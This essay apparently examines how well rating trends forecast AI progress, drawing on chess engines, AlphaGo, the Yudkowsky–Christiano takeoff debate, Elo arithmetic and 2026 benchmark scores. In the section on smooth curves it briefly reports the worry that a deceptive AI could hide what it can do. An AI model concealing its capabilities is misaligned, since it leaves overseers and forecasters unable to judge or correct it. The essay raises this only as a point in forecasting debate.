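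She also warned that easily measured abilities may improve faster than others, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. Game ratings are an extreme case, because developers can test every small change over thousands of games. Forecasters should probably assume slower progress in less measurable abilities, such as managing a project, than in chess.

### Crossing the human range

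*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020, written mainly by Grace) estimates that machines took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman. The period starts in 1957 with the Bernstein program, which was rated about 800 and was apparently the first to play complete games of chess. It ends in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish list, above the top human, Garry Kasparov, who was rated 2851.

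That is an average gain of 43 points a year. From 2006 to July 2020, the top rating on the Swedish list rose by an average of 47 points a year, to 3558. Human level therefore doesn't seem to have been a barrier or a turning point for chess programs.

The starting point is uncertain. The rating of 800 comes from a diagram in a 1999 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts couldn't find his source. Another unsourced diagram shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. The end point depends on comparing ratings from separate pools of humans and computers, and a mismatch of 100 points would move it by about two years. Counting Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 as the end would give a span of 40 years. AI Impacts didn't use that date because winning one match doesn't prove that Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

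The choice of range matters even more. At 43 points a year, a program takes only 16 years to go from 2200, roughly professional level, to 2902. The shorter period is probably more relevant to an employer who wants to know how soon AI will overtake its staff, because an adequate employee and an excellent one differ much less than a beginner and a world champion do.

### Was AlphaGo a jump?

In March 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. The match later became a test case in a debate about whether AI will transform the world suddenly or gradually enough to leave time to prepare. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises the two sides. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects gradual change, though he gives sudden change about a one-in-three chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky,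 who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects sudden change.

Christiano uses chess engines as an example of smooth progress. He attributes the jump in the strength of Go programs to how little people had previously invested in them. A single programmer had done most of the work on Zen, a leading earlier program, while DeepMind had a large team and far more computing power. He expects fewer such jumps in the technologies that will matter most, because many companies will already be spending heavily on them.

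In an online discussion in September 2021, he tried to work out how far ahead of schedule progress in Go had been. The best programs of 2012 played at a strong amateur level. By his estimate, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 was four or five stones better, only slightly ahead of a trend of one stone a year. A 2017 successor was about eight stones better than that version. After allowing for extra computing power, he concluded that Go had been five or six years ahead of schedule.

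He then repeated the calculation in Elo. By DeepMind's figures, the 2017 program was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. At an earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of 5, which put the program 11 years ahead. He took off at least two years for faster hardware and some more because self-play tends to exaggerate rating differences, which left seven to nine. But his final guess was ten years, which he accepted was much more than five. Go may therefore have had a jump of about the size that AI Impacts looked for in chess and didn't find.

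Yudkowsky distrusted the calculation in stones. He suspected someone had looked for a measure that made AlphaGo seem predictable, and he asked what chess progress would look like measured in pawn handicaps. Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed Elo difference of about 230 points, and that the graph of Go progress, which came from Grace's report, was older than AlphaGo's victories.

The two games fit Christiano's explanation fairly well. Programmers had put decades of work into chess, and neural networks moved chess programs only a year or two ahead of their trend. Go had received much less effort, and its programs moved about ten years ahead of theirs. But two games are a small sample, and investment isn't the only difference between them. Neural networks may have helped more in Go because earlier programs had trouble judging positions. The explanation also makes forecasting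 harder, because a forecaster would need to predict when a large company will take an interest in a neglected problem.

### Smooth curves found afterwards

Yudkowsky's broader objection is that progress may be smooth on some measure and still bring sudden changes in what people care about. This would apply even if Go ratings had risen in a straight line. The Astral Codex Ten essay gives the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. The increase from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the increase from 66 to 200 transforms society.

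Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, gave GPT-3 as a real example in the comments. Language models had improved steadily at predicting the next word in a standard collection of text, and GPT-3 roughly continued the trend. But nobody could have worked out from the trend at what score a model would become useful. Yudkowsky added that people could predict such turning points if they had watched AI develop on several other planets and noted where on the trend each one came.

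Another comment on the essay argues that someone can always find a measure, a group or a period for which progress looks like a straight line. DeepMind's internal ratings of its Go programs from 2014 to 2018 might have formed a smooth curve, but they wouldn't have helped outsiders who saw only the matches.

This objection is correct about curves that people choose after seeing the results, since a change of scale can straighten any rising series. The best reply is to choose the measure and publish the forecast before the results are in, so that the forecast can fail. Grace had published the rate of one stone a year by December 2013. Extending it from 2012 predicts a gain of 5 stones by 2017, but by Christiano's estimates the gain was 12 or 13, so the forecast failed. The reply supports the use of trends in general, but this failure makes Go a poor example of a reliable one.

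Christiano answered Yudkowsky by offering to forecast other measures, such as benchmark scores, jobs done by AI or how much people pay for it. Yudkowsky could propose another measure if he thought these were the wrong ones. Yudkowsky doubts that income or jobs would give much warning, because regulation can keep a working technology off the market and a deceptive AI could hide what it can do.

Christiano's approach seems better for most practical forecasts, since an employer who cares about jobs can track jobs directly. It works less well for something that has never happened, such as an AI designing a new kind of weapon, because there may be no earlier values to extrapolate, and a smooth curve for a related ability won't show where the new one begins.

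### From winning nine games in ten to losing nine in ten

Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, makes a similar point in his 2025 essay *Horses*. Engines improved steadily for two centuries, but most horses in the United States disappeared within about twenty years. He writes that chess computers improved by 50 Elo points a year. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90%.

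The general point is right, but the numbers are inconsistent. A player who scores 90% is rated 382 points above the opponent, and one who scores 10% is rated 382 points below. Falling from 90% to 10% therefore requires a swing of about 763 points, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. A gain of 500 points in ten years would lower the grandmaster's score only from 81% to 19%. For the score to fall from 90% to 10% in ten years, computers would have had to gain 76 points a year.

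The starting date also looks too late, at least for the best players. ChessBase, a chess news site, reported in an article apparently from 2003 that the top computers and top 20 grandmasters had been level for about five years. A decade earlier the humans had been about 300 points ahead, which corresponds to a score of 85%. If the two sides were level in about 2000, a rate of 50 points a year puts the swing between roughly 1993 and 2008.

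Fifteen years is still short compared with the 49 that computers needed to get from beginner to champion. The swing seems sudden because the expected score changes slowly when one side is far ahead and quickly when the two sides are close. Its length depends on the rate of improvement:

years from 10% to 90% = 763 / yearly Elo gain

At the earlier Go rate of 200 points a year, a professional would go from winning 90% of games to losing 90% in a little under four years. At the rate between 2012 and 2017, about 640 points a year, the same change would take 14 months.

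The article also shows how a steady trend can give the wrong date. At 50 points a year, computers should have gained 250 points during the five years when the two sides were level, enough to raise their expected score against the same players from 50% to 81%. A forecast based on that trend could have been several years too early about when computers would pull clearly ahead. Grandmasters may have learned how to play against computers, or the programs' gains against one another may have overstated their gains against people.

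### From a rating to a date

A steady rating can forecast when a program will beat a given opponent, if the opponent's rating is on the same scale. The date of a practical effect also depends on the level at which the effect begins:

years until the effect = (rating at which it begins − current rating) / yearly gain

Take a program rated 2500 that gains 50 points a year.

| Event | Rating needed | Years away |
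|---|---|---|
| It can give a player rated 2000 a hard game | Below 2500 | Already happened |
| It draws level with a champion rated 2850 | 2850 | 7 |
| It scores 90% against that champion | 3232 | 15 |
| People stop holding chess tournaments | Unknown | No forecast |

Even with more data, we might not be able to complete the last row, because there may be no engine rating at which people stop playing chess. Humans played millions of tournament games between 2015 and 2023, long after engines had overtaken them. Spectators and players want a contest between humans, and a stronger engine doesn't replace that. A forecaster could have predicted engine ratings accurately and still been wrong to assume that human chess would end soon after Deep Blue's victory.

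Go programs also became useful well before they beat the best humans. By one account, people trained against Zen when it played at a strong amateur level, and by 2014 it could help players preparing to qualify as professionals. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui the following year. A student who wanted a good sparring partner should therefore have watched for a lower rating than a professional who feared defeat.

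If the rating at which an effect will begin is uncertain, so is the date. For example, if the effect could begin anywhere between 2800 and 3200, and ratings rise 50 points a year, the forecast has a range of eight years even if the rating never departs from its trend. Finding out the ratings at which similar effects began in the past, or trying the program on a small amount of the real task, would be more useful than making the ratings more precise, which wouldn't narrow the range.

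Equal gains can also differ greatly in practical value. Grace gives the example of machine translation, where one more percentage point of accuracy is arguably worth much more at 90% than at 30%. Someone who has to check every sentence may save little time until errors become rare.

### Reading the rise on ARC-AGI-3

In 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games, rose far faster than chess ratings ever did. The table includes only scores obtained with the standard harness. Its last column gives each score *s* in Elo-style points, calculated as 400 × log10(*s*/(1 − *s*)).

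| Date in 2026 | Best score | Rise in percentage points | Rise in Elo-style points |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.5% | – | – |
| 9 July | 7.8% | 7.3 | 490 |
| 24 July | 30.2% | 22.4 | 284 |
| 2 September | 62.7% | 32.5 | 236 |
| 9 November | 81.2% | 18.5 | 164 |

The largest step came in September when measured in percentage points, but before the middle of July when measured in Elo-style points, and on the Elo-style scale every later step was smaller than the one before. ARC-AGI-3 scores aren't shares of games won, so converting them to Elo-style points only spaces the same numbers differently. The size of the first step in Elo-style points is especially uncertain because the March score was so close to zero.

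The speed of the rise fits Christiano's account of Go. Developers have put little effort into a new test, so the first serious attempts can bring large gains. It would be a mistake to expect the same speed on tasks that developers have worked on for years.

In late July, someone could have forecast when a model would match the human baseline of about 100% by drawing a straight line through the two July scores. That line reaches 90% on 2 September and 100% a week later. On 2 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. The forecast was therefore slightly late with the memory features and more than two months early with the standard harness. Two scores from different companies, 15 days apart, are also a very weak basis for a trend.

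It is harder to predict when practical effects will arrive because nobody knows which game score they require. Doing most paid freelance projects may take more ability than the games can measure. Astra's and Claude Fable 5.2's scores are already close to the maximum, and a score that has reached the maximum can't be used to forecast when models will be able to do those projects.

For freelance work, it makes more sense to extrapolate from results on paid projects. The best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably when the Remote Labor Index began, and Fable completed 41.3% about a year later. Extending that trend as a straight line in percentage points gives 90% about 16 months after Fable's result, while a straight line in Elo-style points gives 90% after about 10 months. Both dates are rough because the test conditions also changed during that year. Even an exact date wouldn't show when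 clients will stop hiring freelancers, because that also depends on the price and on how much checking the work needs.
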